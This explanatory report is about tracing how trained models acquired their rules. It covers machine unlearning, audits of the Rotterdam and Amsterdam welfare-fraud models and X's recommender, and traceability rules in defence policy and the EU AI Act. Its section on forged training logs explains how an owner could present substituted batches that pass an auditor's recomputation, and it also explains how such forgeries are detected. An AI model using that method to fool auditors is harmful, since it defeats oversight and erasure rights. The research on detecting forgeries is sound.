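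Even an investigator who knew the output for every possible input might not know the rules. In the pump example, one tree tests valve A and then valve B, and another tests B and then A, but they give the same answer in every case. A common measure of a feature's importance is the drop in impurity at its splits. In the tree that starts with A, the split on A removes no impurity and the splits on B remove all of it, so B gets all the importance. In the other tree, A does. An engineer who relied on this measure would blame whichever valve the tree tested second. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) reports a substantial number of such duplicates in the Rashomon sets of four real data sets, with very different importance values for trees that always give the same output.

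### From rules to history

Suppose the investigator has the whole tree and wants to know which data produced it. The table shows four training sets that all lead to a cut-off of 26. The last one comes from a second bank, whose ten customers have incomes of 11, 15, 19, 23, 29, 33, 37, 41, 45 and 49 and the same sequence of outcomes as the original ten.

| Training set | Cut-off | Estimated chance of repayment above it | Why 26 won |
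|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten borrowers | 26 | 0.83 | Tie-break against 34 |
| Without the borrower on 44 | 26 | 0.80 | Best score outright |
| Without the borrower on 48 | 26 | 0.80 | Best score outright |
| The second bank's ten customers | 26 | 0.83 | Tie-break against 35 |

Removing the borrower on 44 leaves the cut-off at 26, but choosing it no longer requires a tie-break. The estimated chance of repayment drops from 0.83 to 0.80, so an investigator who knew how many borrowers to expect might notice that one was missing. She could not tell which one, because removing the borrower on 48 produces the same tree with the same estimates.

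The second bank's tree is also identical to the original, although the two banks share no customers and no income appears in both data sets. If the first bank claimed to have trained on the second bank's customers, no one could disprove the claim from the tree.

### Neural networks and the erasure problem

The same question about neural networks matters for privacy law. Europe's data protection regulation lets people ask a company to erase their data. A company that has trained a model on that data may then also want to remove its effect from the model, which computer scientists call *machine unlearning*. The straightforward method is to retrain the model without the person's record. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, researchers have developed less demanding methods that adjust the network's parameters (its numerical weights) until they resemble those of a retrained network.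 Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting the parameters cannot prove that a company has used either method.

A network learns in many small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, works out for each example how the parameters should change to reduce the error, and applies the average of those changes. A company can log the batch used in each step and the parameters before and after it. To check the log, an auditor recomputes each step from the saved parameters and accepts it if her result is within a tolerance ε of the logged one. She needs the tolerance because computers round numbers differently.

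Thudi and colleagues proved that one such log can fit two data sets that have no example in common. The proof relies on averaging. If the changes that single examples call for have a total variance of σ², the average over a batch of b examples has a variance of σ²/b, and therefore

P(batch average is ε or more from the overall mean) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10 per cent for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1 per cent for a batch of 100,000. Two large batches from the same source will usually move the parameters by almost the same amount, whichever examples they contain. The updates have to match at every step, so a longer training run needs larger batches for the same assurance.

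The theorem assumes that the model's owner can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new examples from the source of the original data, and that each individual example has zero probability of being drawn. Under these conditions, for any tolerance above zero, almost any data set can be extended to a larger one whose log a completely separate data set can also satisfy. No company has unlimited data, and the proof does not describe the separate data set.

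The guarantee is also weaker than some later summaries suggest. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) describes the two training histories as identical, but the theorem guarantees only that each step matches within a tolerance. If someone trained on the substitute data without returning to the logged parameters after each step, small errors could build up. Small differences in parameters can have large effects. When Alkhatib and colleagues altered five image-recognition networks by at most 2 per cent of the overall size of their parameters, the networks changed their answers on between 24 and 99 per cent of test images. The theorem therefore establishes that the log fits both data sets, but not that both would have led to the same model in an ordinary training run.

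Thudi and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Using batches of 1,000 examples, they found substitute batches that reproduced single training steps to within about one millionth, in the units of the parameters. They call these results initial.

An owner who receives an erasure request could, in principle, leave the model unchanged and present a training log that omits the person's record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim about removal outsiders can audit is that the owner ran a particular procedure designed for them to check. They add that if several data sets are consistent with a model's training log, nobody can attribute the model's failures to particular examples without further assumptions about how training went. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for cryptographically proving that an owner carried out unlearning, includes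 resistance to substituted batches among its requirements.

### How far the replies go

Later researchers have asked whether anyone could make such a substitution without being detected. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) sets out conditions that an auditor can check on the saved parameters. When these conditions hold, only one set of examples could have produced the training step. They held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. In a talk of the same title, Baluta proposed using the test to settle lawsuits in which artists accuse companies of training on their work.

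Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that this approach accepts no rounding error, which is realistic only if the auditor has the original hardware and software. To measure the rounding errors that arise in honest recomputation, they logged training runs for four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters and recomputed them ten times. At standard precision, these errors never exceeded about 10⁻⁶. When they used the published substitution methods to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least ten thousand times larger than those from honest recomputation at standard precision, and about a hundred times larger in the least precise number format they tested. An auditor who knows the normal size of the errors would notice either difference.

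Replacing one example in a large batch is harder to detect because the other examples outweigh its effect. In the least precise format, the errors from a single replacement were sometimes no larger than those in an honest log. This case matters most for privacy, because an erasure request typically concerns one person's record. But training normally uses each record many times, and a false log would have to pass the check each time. Suliman and colleagues found that the errors varied widely over a run and were larger where the network still fitted the example badly, as is common early in training.

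An auditor can also set the error limit too low. One of the networks was trained on one type of graphics processor and recomputed on another, which produced errors of about 10⁻⁶ without any cheating. An auditor who had tested only her own machine might set the limit at 10⁻⁸ and accuse an honest company.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question through geometry. They ask what fraction of all possible data points would change the parameters almost exactly as a given point does, within a tolerance ε. Under mild conditions the volume of such points shrinks like

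ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values that describe a data point and r counts the directions in which the point can vary with little effect on the update. If d is 10 and r is 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter makes the volume ten thousand times smaller. A suitable substitute is therefore very unlikely to turn up by chance. Somebody would have to construct it, and it would probably look unusual enough for a statistical test to pick out. The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Thudi and colleagues, who let the batches grow as large as necessary.

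These replies make a false log risky for a company that must hand over its saved parameters and batches. They are much less useful to an investigator who has only the finished network, because all their tests require the log.

### What investigators can still recover

Rules carry some information about their training data. The asthma rule is good evidence that asthmatics in the data died less often than otherwise similar patients, whatever the reason. A detailed tree can expose individuals, because tree software often stores the number of training cases in each group. In the loan tree without its one-question limit, the stored numbers would show exactly one past borrower with an income between 26 and 30, who repaid, and exactly one with an income between 30 and 34, who defaulted. A neighbour who knew that one of them had borrowed from the bank might work out that person's income range and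 whether they repaid.

Neural networks memorise some of their training examples too. If a chatbot reproduces a long private letter word for word, it almost certainly trained on a copy. A looser resemblance is much weaker evidence that the model trained on the original. Alkhatib and colleagues prompted an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, and it drew SpongeBob SquarePants, a character they say was absent from its training data. They also cite a language model that had been made to unlearn the Harry Potter novels but could still infer a good deal about the stories from sources such as Wikipedia.

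For examples that a network does not reproduce, investigators can use *membership inference*, a family of statistical tests for whether a record was in the training set. Many of these tests rely on the tendency of networks to fit their training examples better than new ones. Suppose a hospital's network predicts one patient's outcome more confidently than it does for 95 per cent of comparable patients outside the training set. That suggests the patient's record was in the training set, but one in twenty of the patients outside it would also get a prediction at least as confident.

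A company can also contest the statistical evidence by producing a training log in which the record never appears. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies the idea of substituted batches to these disputes. Measurements by Suliman and colleagues suggest that an auditor who recomputed such a log would usually catch the substitution, if she knew how large an error could arise on the machines involved without any substitution.

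## What have outside investigators been able to trace in deployed systems?

The access a model's owner grants determines whether an outsider can recompute a training log, or test the model at all. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With *black-box access*, an auditor can submit inputs of her choice and study the outputs. *White-box access* also lets her inspect the system's internals (for a neural network, its parameters and the intermediate values it computes) and train it further. *Grey-box access* covers only some of the internals. *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how people built and use the system, including source code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

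An auditor can have full white-box access but no outside-the-box access, like someone who has the loan tree but not the bank's records. Casper and colleagues say that white-box access alone does not let an auditor examine the training data or use the source code. They argue that outside-the-box access lets auditors trace problems to data sets and to developers' decisions, and they cite audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training sets. Such audits show what a model could have learned from, but auditors would need more evidence to say which outputs, if any, the material changed.

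### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a learned model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped to build, ran 315 variables about each person through 500 boosted trees of up to nine questions each to produce a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked recipients by score and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people at the top. Some only had to produce bank statements or proof of address, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes.

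Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years trying to get the code, model file and training data behind a system of this kind. It contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave it this much access.

The source code arrived early, with a list of the variables. In the code, the journalists found a script that checks whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status are over-represented in the top tenth of scores. The city's handbook for data scientists does not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. No amount of testing the model would have uncovered this, because a check that nobody runs has no effect on the model. (The city said that other internal assessments later found bias it could not remove, and that it suspended the model for that reason.)

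The inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance and about 20 variables concerning language. One variable was a code for the language a person spoke, and for many recipients the code was 0. People with that code were over-represented among the high scores, but the city admitted that it did not understand what 0 meant. An investigator could trace someone's high score to that 0 but could not determine what it recorded about the person.

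With the model file, the journalists could run the model themselves. To isolate the effect of gender, they scored two copies of the training data, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female. The model put 1.25 times as many women as men in the top tenth. They used the same method to separate the effect of parenthood from that of related circumstances. Parents in the data were over-represented in the top tenth by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists gave everyone one child, the factor was only 1.09, so much of the difference came from other variables, such as past relationships. Changing everyone's Dutch from strong to poor multiplied the number of people above the threshold by about 2.2.

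All of these experiments compare inputs with outputs, so someone with black-box access could in principle have run them, but they required millions of scores, the full list of variables and realistic profiles of recipients to alter. More than 130 dependencies link the variables (a person recorded as childless cannot have two children), which the journalists worked out from the code and the data to avoid testing impossible profiles.

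### The data that Rotterdam released by accident

The city refused to hand over the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with charts of each variable's distribution. When the journalists opened the page's source, they found the rows of data behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city later said this should not have happened.

Rotterdam's training data had about 12,700 rows, each describing someone the city had already investigated. People under 27 make up 6.93 per cent of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative sample of that size would include about 880 of them, but the training data had 52. Yet by the city's own measure, age was the most important variable, nearly three times as important as the next, and younger people got higher scores.

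A decision tree assigns a value to everyone, including people unlike anyone it was trained on. If the lowest age cut-off in a tree is 32, a recipient aged 22 gets the value the software calculated from everyone under 32 in the training data, most of whom may have been 28 or older. Lighthouse Reports warns that with so few young people to learn from, the model could easily have extrapolated from spurious patterns.

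This is as close as the journalists came to the origin of a rule, but it does not establish what caused the rule. The rows lacked the label, the column that recorded whether the investigation had found a breach of the rules, so the journalists could not tell how many of the 52 had committed one. They also could not retrain the model without those 52 people, or with more young people, to see whether young people's scores would fall.

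The way the city chose people to investigate may have shaped the rules too. Some people entered the training data through random sampling, others through anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at one group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Suppose that investigations find a breach 60 per cent of the time when they follow a tip and 30 per cent of the time when they are part of a campaign. If 80 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men were investigated because of tips and the rest through campaigns, the records would show breaches by 54 women and 36 men, even if women and men in the city broke welfare rules equally often. A model trained on those records would rate women as riskier. Lighthouse Reports considers such distortions very likely in Rotterdam, but it did not know which people the city had picked at random, so it could not say which groups the distortions affected.

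The missing label also limits what the study can show about bias. The journalists could show that women scored higher than otherwise identical men, but not whether the model was wrong about women more often. They had to test the model on its own training data, in which about half the people had a recorded breach, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. A synthetic data set gave mostly similar results, but the journalists had modelled it on the same training data. The city also retrained the model every year. It released the version from 2020 and 2021, which shared 70 per cent of its variables with the version from 2017 and 2018, so someone the city investigated in 2018 can't rely on the released file to explain why.

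### Amsterdam's model, before and after a change

Amsterdam was still developing a similar model when Lighthouse Reports asked for its records in early 2023. The city complied immediately, which surprised the journalists. The model scored welfare applications on whether they deserved investigation, and those above 0.56 went to an investigator. It used only 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded an applicant's gender or ethnic background, and it belonged to the same family as the additive model that revealed the asthma pattern.

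Because the city disclosed work in progress, the journalists could follow one change to the training and its results. The city trained its first model on past investigations and tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

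These comparisons use the city's chosen measure of fairness, the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. The city chose it because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Figures for the original model show how much the results depend on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
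| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the measure in the last row, the model was less favorable to Dutch applicants, because its flags against them were more often wrong.

To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data. Among past applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. Among those whose cases had not, it did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. If the city changed nothing else, this comparison identifies a cause in the training history, much as researchers did when they retrained the hospital algorithm on a different label. Reweighting also widened a gap already present in the first model, which had wrongly flagged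 full-time parents more often than other people who had done nothing wrong.

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations, with a higher share finding a problem, but the number of investigations rose and the share stayed about the same as under the old process. In November the city announced that it was shelving the pilot.

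The development record explains only part of this failure. More than half the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had ordinarily flagged about 7 per cent of people. A threshold of 0.56 was therefore probably too low, and the city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports could not trace the reversed bias to a cause. The same model had treated the nationality groups almost alike on the earlier applications, so something else must have differed in the pilot, such as the mix of applicants or the way staff judged flagged cases. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

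European data protection law kept Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received totals for each group. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which auditors write their tests on mock data and the developer runs them on the real data. In Amsterdam, this gave the journalists the error rates they had lacked in Rotterdam, but they had to trust the city's calculations. They saw no sign of tampering, but they found that when the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not reproduce its division of the data into training and test cases, and some results differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Without that division, nobody can retrain exactly the same model, or be sure that a case used to test it had not also helped to train it. A single number, the random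 seed, usually determines the division, so the city might have avoided the problem by saving the seed.

### A walk backwards through X's code

The social network X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code for its recommender in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the updated code, about 615,000 lines. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits that found only one that inspected source code, and that one concerned news apps.

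Bekavac and Mayer started with the code that assembles the timeline a user sees. They traced each signal back towards the component that produces it, until they either found the source in the release or reached something that X had not published. They call this procedure a *backwards walk*, and they call a missing component that running code depends on a *dead end*. Reading all the code from beginning to end would have taken too long and would still have missed the settings that X keeps elsewhere.

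Bekavac and Mayer set aside any code that X's current system never calls. The release still contained three pipelines from 2023, with 36 references to settings it no longer includes. They say that without this check they would have reported on mechanisms that X no longer runs.

They sorted what remained into four classes.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
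| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The multiplier for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III, interface only | That the code calls something, and what comes back | The model that predicts likes and replies |
| IV, opaque | A name | The table that lists "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

Consider a reply by a verified user, scored for a viewer who doesn't follow that user. The post has to be less than 48 hours old. An external model then predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like it or answer it, and the code combines them:

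score = Σ w_i × p_i

where p_i is the predicted probability of an action and w_i is the weight that X attaches to that action. The release contains 30 weight settings, and every one defaults to 0.0. Taken literally, the published code would give every post a score of zero, so X must set the real weights somewhere else. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by another 0.75 because the post is a reply, leaving 0.5625 of the original, unless X has changed those values too. Finally, four filters can remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The filters are there to read, but the release contains no definition of spam.

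Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, with three in Class II, six in Class III and four in Class IV. The dead ends include the ranking models, the weights, Grok's prompts and label definitions, and the process that selects evergreen posts. So the gaps are mostly in ranking and filtering, where an auditor would most want to know what X has chosen.

One of Grok's labels records a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and it doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. They also found code that can log how many posts of each kind a viewer received, but they could not determine whether X had switched the logging on or where the logs would go.

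X's treatment of paying users was once written as a readable rule but now depends on what a trained model has learned. If a post's author had a paid blue checkmark, the 2023 code multiplied the post's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Even then, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that nobody outside the company could work out the effect on reach, which might be less than double or more than fourfold depending on the user and the post. In the 2025 code the multipliers no longer operate, but the checkmark is one of the inputs to the ranking model. The model may have learned to rank paying authors' posts higher, lower or no differently, and an auditor would need the model to find out.

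Bekavac and Mayer limit their findings to the released code, since they could not observe which parts X runs or with what settings. Researchers can study the recommender's effects without this information. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the algorithmic feed appeared to shift political opinions in a conservative direction. The code audit couldn't have detected that shift, and the experiment doesn't identify which component of the recommender caused it.

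### X's later releases

In January 2026 X published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the recommender uses a neural network adapted from an earlier version of Grok, and X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called the code a "redacted" version of the algorithm and said such releases give a pretence of transparency. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that preferences once visible in the source code are now built into the trained model, which learned to favour whatever attracts likes and replies. This is a plausible account of how a bias could arise, but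 outsiders can't test it without the model and its training data.

xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes a May update that added a pipeline people can run on their own computers. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the August release expanded the code to 10 to 15 times its previous size and included the weights for different signals. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules, saying that spammers could exploit them. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's product head, Keith Coleman, said that outsiders could run the ranker themselves.

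The published weights let an auditor do a sum that the zeros in the 2025 code ruled out. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code with AI help, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. If the model predicts a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply, those two terms contribute

0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

and the reply counts for twice as much as the like, though it is five times less likely. The blog also corrects a popular misreading. People had divided the weight for reporting a post, 234, by the weight for a like and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. But the weights apply to the predicted behaviour of one viewer, not to the number of reports and likes a post has received.

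Under Bekavac and Mayer's scheme, weights like these would move from Class II to Class I, provided that X really uses them. The auditor still can't explain the 2 per cent. An anonymous guide to the release, *What's missing* (2026), lists the ranking model's live parameters, Grok's prompts and several cut-offs among the things X left out. Even with those parameters, she could only reproduce the prediction, and would have to look in the training data for its origin. The August release closes one of the most important gaps in the scoring but leaves the learned part of the system about as hard to trace as before. The count of 13 applies only to the September 2025 code, and a comparable figure for the new code would require repeating the walk.

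### Comparing the cases

| Material | What investigators learned | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Rotterdam had a bias check that nobody used; X's ranking model receives authors' verification status | Whether X runs the published code, and with which settings |
| Model file | How a change of gender, age or language alters a Rotterdam score | Why training linked those traits to fraud |
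| Training data without labels | Rotterdam's model had only 52 people under 27 to learn from | Whether that gap caused young people's high scores |
| Results for two versions of a model | Reweighting nearly removed Amsterdam's nationality gap on earlier applications | Why the gap reversed in the pilot |
| Effects on users | X's algorithmic feed appeared to shift political opinions | Which part of the recommender was responsible |

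Amsterdam's reweighting came closest to a causal test in the three investigations, but the developer carried it out. No outsider retrained a model. In Rotterdam, the journalists had the training code and nearly all the data, but one missing column prevented them from retraining the model.

Three cases can show that such gaps occur, but not how common they are, partly because the owners decided what investigators would see. Rotterdam was the exception among dozens of cities in how much it disclosed. Lighthouse Reports came to believe that Amsterdam was so open because it had worked hard to make its model fair and transparent. X chooses which files to publish. Systems that nobody has examined may have worse records, or better ones that their owners keep private.

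Investigators' findings also tend to appear after a system has been retired or changed. Rotterdam agreed to release its model in autumn 2022, more than a year after the city had stopped using it. By the time Bekavac and Mayer's audit appeared in November 2026, X had published a rewritten recommender and expanded it at least twice.

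## What do responsible-AI policies and safety standards require to be traced?

The journalists who studied Rotterdam and Amsterdam worked with whatever records the two cities had kept and were willing to release. Policies, laws and engineering standards set out which records the owner of an AI system should have. Some cover only decision logs, while many also cover the data, labels and design choices that went into training. But hardly any require the owner to work out why training produced one rule rather than another.

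### The Pentagon's traceability principle

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives the wording of each. The traceability principle commits the department to developing and deploying AI so that "relevant personnel" appropriately understand the technology, the development process and the methods of operation. That includes auditable methods, data sources, and design procedures and documentation.

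Most of this is a development record, because the choice of data sources and design procedures comes before a system's first decision. Decision logs might count as methods of operation, but the principle doesn't mention them. Its aim is understanding, which documents can support but not guarantee. A programme manager could have complete records of a model's data and design while nobody on the team could explain why a threshold has the value it does. It is debatable whether that team would have an "appropriate" understanding.

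The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, drafted the original wording in 2019. Its *AI Principles* said the department's engineering should be advanced enough for "technical experts" to have this understanding. The department replaced the experts with relevant personnel and dropped the mention of engineering, but hardly changed the list of things to understand. The new wording includes commanders and operators, who may need to know a system's limits more urgently than its engineers do. But an operator can do the job with a much shallower grasp of training, and the adopted principle no longer makes clear that anyone must have the engineer's knowledge.

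The Board's commentary treats development and deployment separately. During development, the right people in the department should receive the design method, the design documents and the data sources. The Board recommends *datasheets*, in which a data set's creators record their assumptions, whom they sampled and when, how they cleaned and labelled the data, and what people might use it for. A datasheet for Rotterdam's training data could have shown which people the city had picked at random and which after a tip, something the journalists never learned.

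For deployment, the Board suggests reviews after missions and logs of who used a system and for what purpose. Nobody can trace all the data taken in by a system that keeps learning while in use, so the Board proposes that the department automatically test such a system with hypothetical cases from time to time. The Board thinks the results can provide a sufficient history of how the system operated.

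Suppose the bank retrained its loan tree after every new outcome and tested it each week with an invented applicant on 30. One week the answer changes from approve to refuse. The test shows when the answer changed, but not why. A new borrower on 30 who defaulted would have moved the cut-off from 26 to 34. So would a new borrower on 50 who repaid, because that repayment breaks the tie in favour of 34, with a weighted impurity of 0.152 against 0.156 for 26. The bank would then turn down applicants on 30 because somebody on 50 had repaid a loan, and the weekly test results would be the same in both cases.

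The Board discusses explainable AI under reliability, not traceability. It considers explaining the logic behind a recommendation important for trust, at least in the near term, and would vary the level of explanation with the stakes. Such an explanation would cover how a system reached its recommendation but not where the logic came from.

### The principle's standing in 2026

In a May 2021 memo, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed that the five principles apply to all its AI, at any scale, in both business and war. It added six tenets for putting them into practice, one of which is to include responsible AI in the requirements for each system.

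In a January 2026 strategy memo, the renamed Department of War (2026) describes responsible AI in terms of models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. The memo doesn't mention traceability or the five principles, and it neither repeals nor confirms them. But it orders the department's AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy, and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Because the principles are departmental policy, the board could presumably waive a documentation requirement that rests on them alone. The memo also sets a target of fielding the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to collect records of how a vendor trained them.

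President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), requires national-security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not list traceability. The closest requirement is controllability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. An agency could meet that standard by keeping good logs and having a way to shut the system off. The memorandum also ordered the department to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

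The principles are still in place. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on them in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* summarises GAO's finding that the department has adopted the principles and tenets to guide responsible AI, while the department's 2026 strategy prioritises speed. The 2020 announcement is now in a "historical collection" on the department's website, but this archival label does not repeal the principles.

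The auditors surveyed officials about ten of more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Ten projects are too few to estimate how the other 290 or so are doing. The tenets also cover much besides traceability, so the four may have fallen short in some other respect.

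Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten responsible-AI posts in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were incomplete in April. A working council meant to coordinate this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

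Traceability has meanwhile returned in a narrower form, in an instruction on software rather than in tenets. The instruction took effect in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant data sets they use to generate or test software, so that others can trace AI-driven components. An investigator can use these records to find out which model wrote a faulty routine, but she would need the vendor's training records to learn why the model wrote it that way.

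### NATO, the OECD and the EU's expert group

The Defense Innovation Board chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the United States had approved in May 2019. Under those principles, the people who build and run AI should keep data sets, processes and "decisions" traceable throughout a system's life, so that others can analyse its outputs and have their questions answered. The word "decisions" could mean what the system decided about a borrower or what its developers decided about the data. On a broad reading, the principles cover both decision logs and development records. In 2024 the OECD moved traceability from its principle on robustness and safety to its principle on accountability.

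NATO combined traceability and explainability in one of the principles it adopted in October 2021. Its members' military AI should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of review methods, sources and procedures, and either NATO or its members should verify and validate it. The wording is similar to the Pentagon's but less detailed. "Sources" may well include data sources, but a government could comply without documenting how the data was labelled.

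The European Commission's expert group on AI was more explicit in its ethics guidelines of April 2019. According to PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on the ethics and law of information technology, the group recommended that developers document a system's decisions and the data sets and processes behind them, including how they gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used. This documentation should let people identify why a decision was wrong and prevent similar mistakes.

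That expected benefit is an explanation of what caused an error, but the duty is only to keep records. For some errors, the records make the cause easy to find. If a note had said that the hospital algorithm's label was medical cost, an investigator would have quickly found the cause of its racial gap. The pneumonia data would have been less helpful, however well documented, because they didn't include which patients had gone to intensive care.

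In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll distils such documents into a standard that is stricter than most of them. Under this standard, an account of how a system worked and how people created it must explain the system's behaviour. Kroll also stresses that people must understand the mechanical records and the human decisions behind them, since a record that nobody can interpret does little for accountability. Kroll compared the standard's requirements with existing tools and found gaps, so practitioners in 2021 could not have met the whole standard.

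### Development records under the EU AI Act

None of these principles can be enforced in court on its own, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 can be. Its main duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include tools for scoring credit and assessing eligibility for welfare benefits. The Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so it and the NATO principles rarely apply to the same model.

Article 10 deals with data. The provider, meaning the company or authority that develops a system or has it developed, must manage its training, validation and test data with attention to:

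- the design choices behind the data, and where the data came from
- labelling, cleaning and other preparation
- assumptions about what the data measure
- possible biases and gaps.

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up a technical file before a system goes on the market. The provider must then keep the file for ten years. Annex IV requires the file to describe the steps of development, the general logic of the algorithms, what the system optimises for, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. The file must also describe the training methods, where the data came from and how people labelled the data.

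These are records of development, and they must give reasons for design choices as well as list what went into the system. A provider that trained a hospital algorithm on cost would have to state that it optimises for cost. A bank that picked its decision tree from a Rashomon set because a credit expert preferred it would arguably have to record that preference too, since it was a main design choice.

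Even a careful file would probably omit the tie between 26 and 34, because the software settled it and a bank can't give reasons for a choice it doesn't know about. Annex IV also doesn't mention random seeds, so a provider could complete its file and still be unable to reproduce how it divided the data, as happened in Amsterdam.

Besides the file, the Act gives market surveillance authorities access to the training, validation and test data, and to the source code if documents and tests prove insufficient. With that access, an authority could retrain a model on altered data, which the journalists in Rotterdam could not do, and use the results to develop a causal account. The Act doesn't require the authority or the provider to produce such an account, and it gives journalists and affected people no comparable access.

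### Logs under the AI Act, and the dates

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These logs are meant to help people spot risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. A bank with a credit model must decide for itself which events to record. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

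Article 12 covers the traceability of a system's *functioning*, which is output-level traceability. A compliance officer who only searched the Act for "traceability" could conclude that good logs are enough and miss the requirements in Articles 10 and 11.

In 2026 the EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, including credit and welfare, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a model that a bank installs in 2026 may never have a technical file.

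### Explanations for the people affected

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people seriously affected by a high-risk system's output, for instance through a refused loan, the right to ask the organisation using the system for an explanation. The organisation must describe the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Neither description requires information from the training history, so an organisation that bought the system from a vendor and has no development records could still comply.

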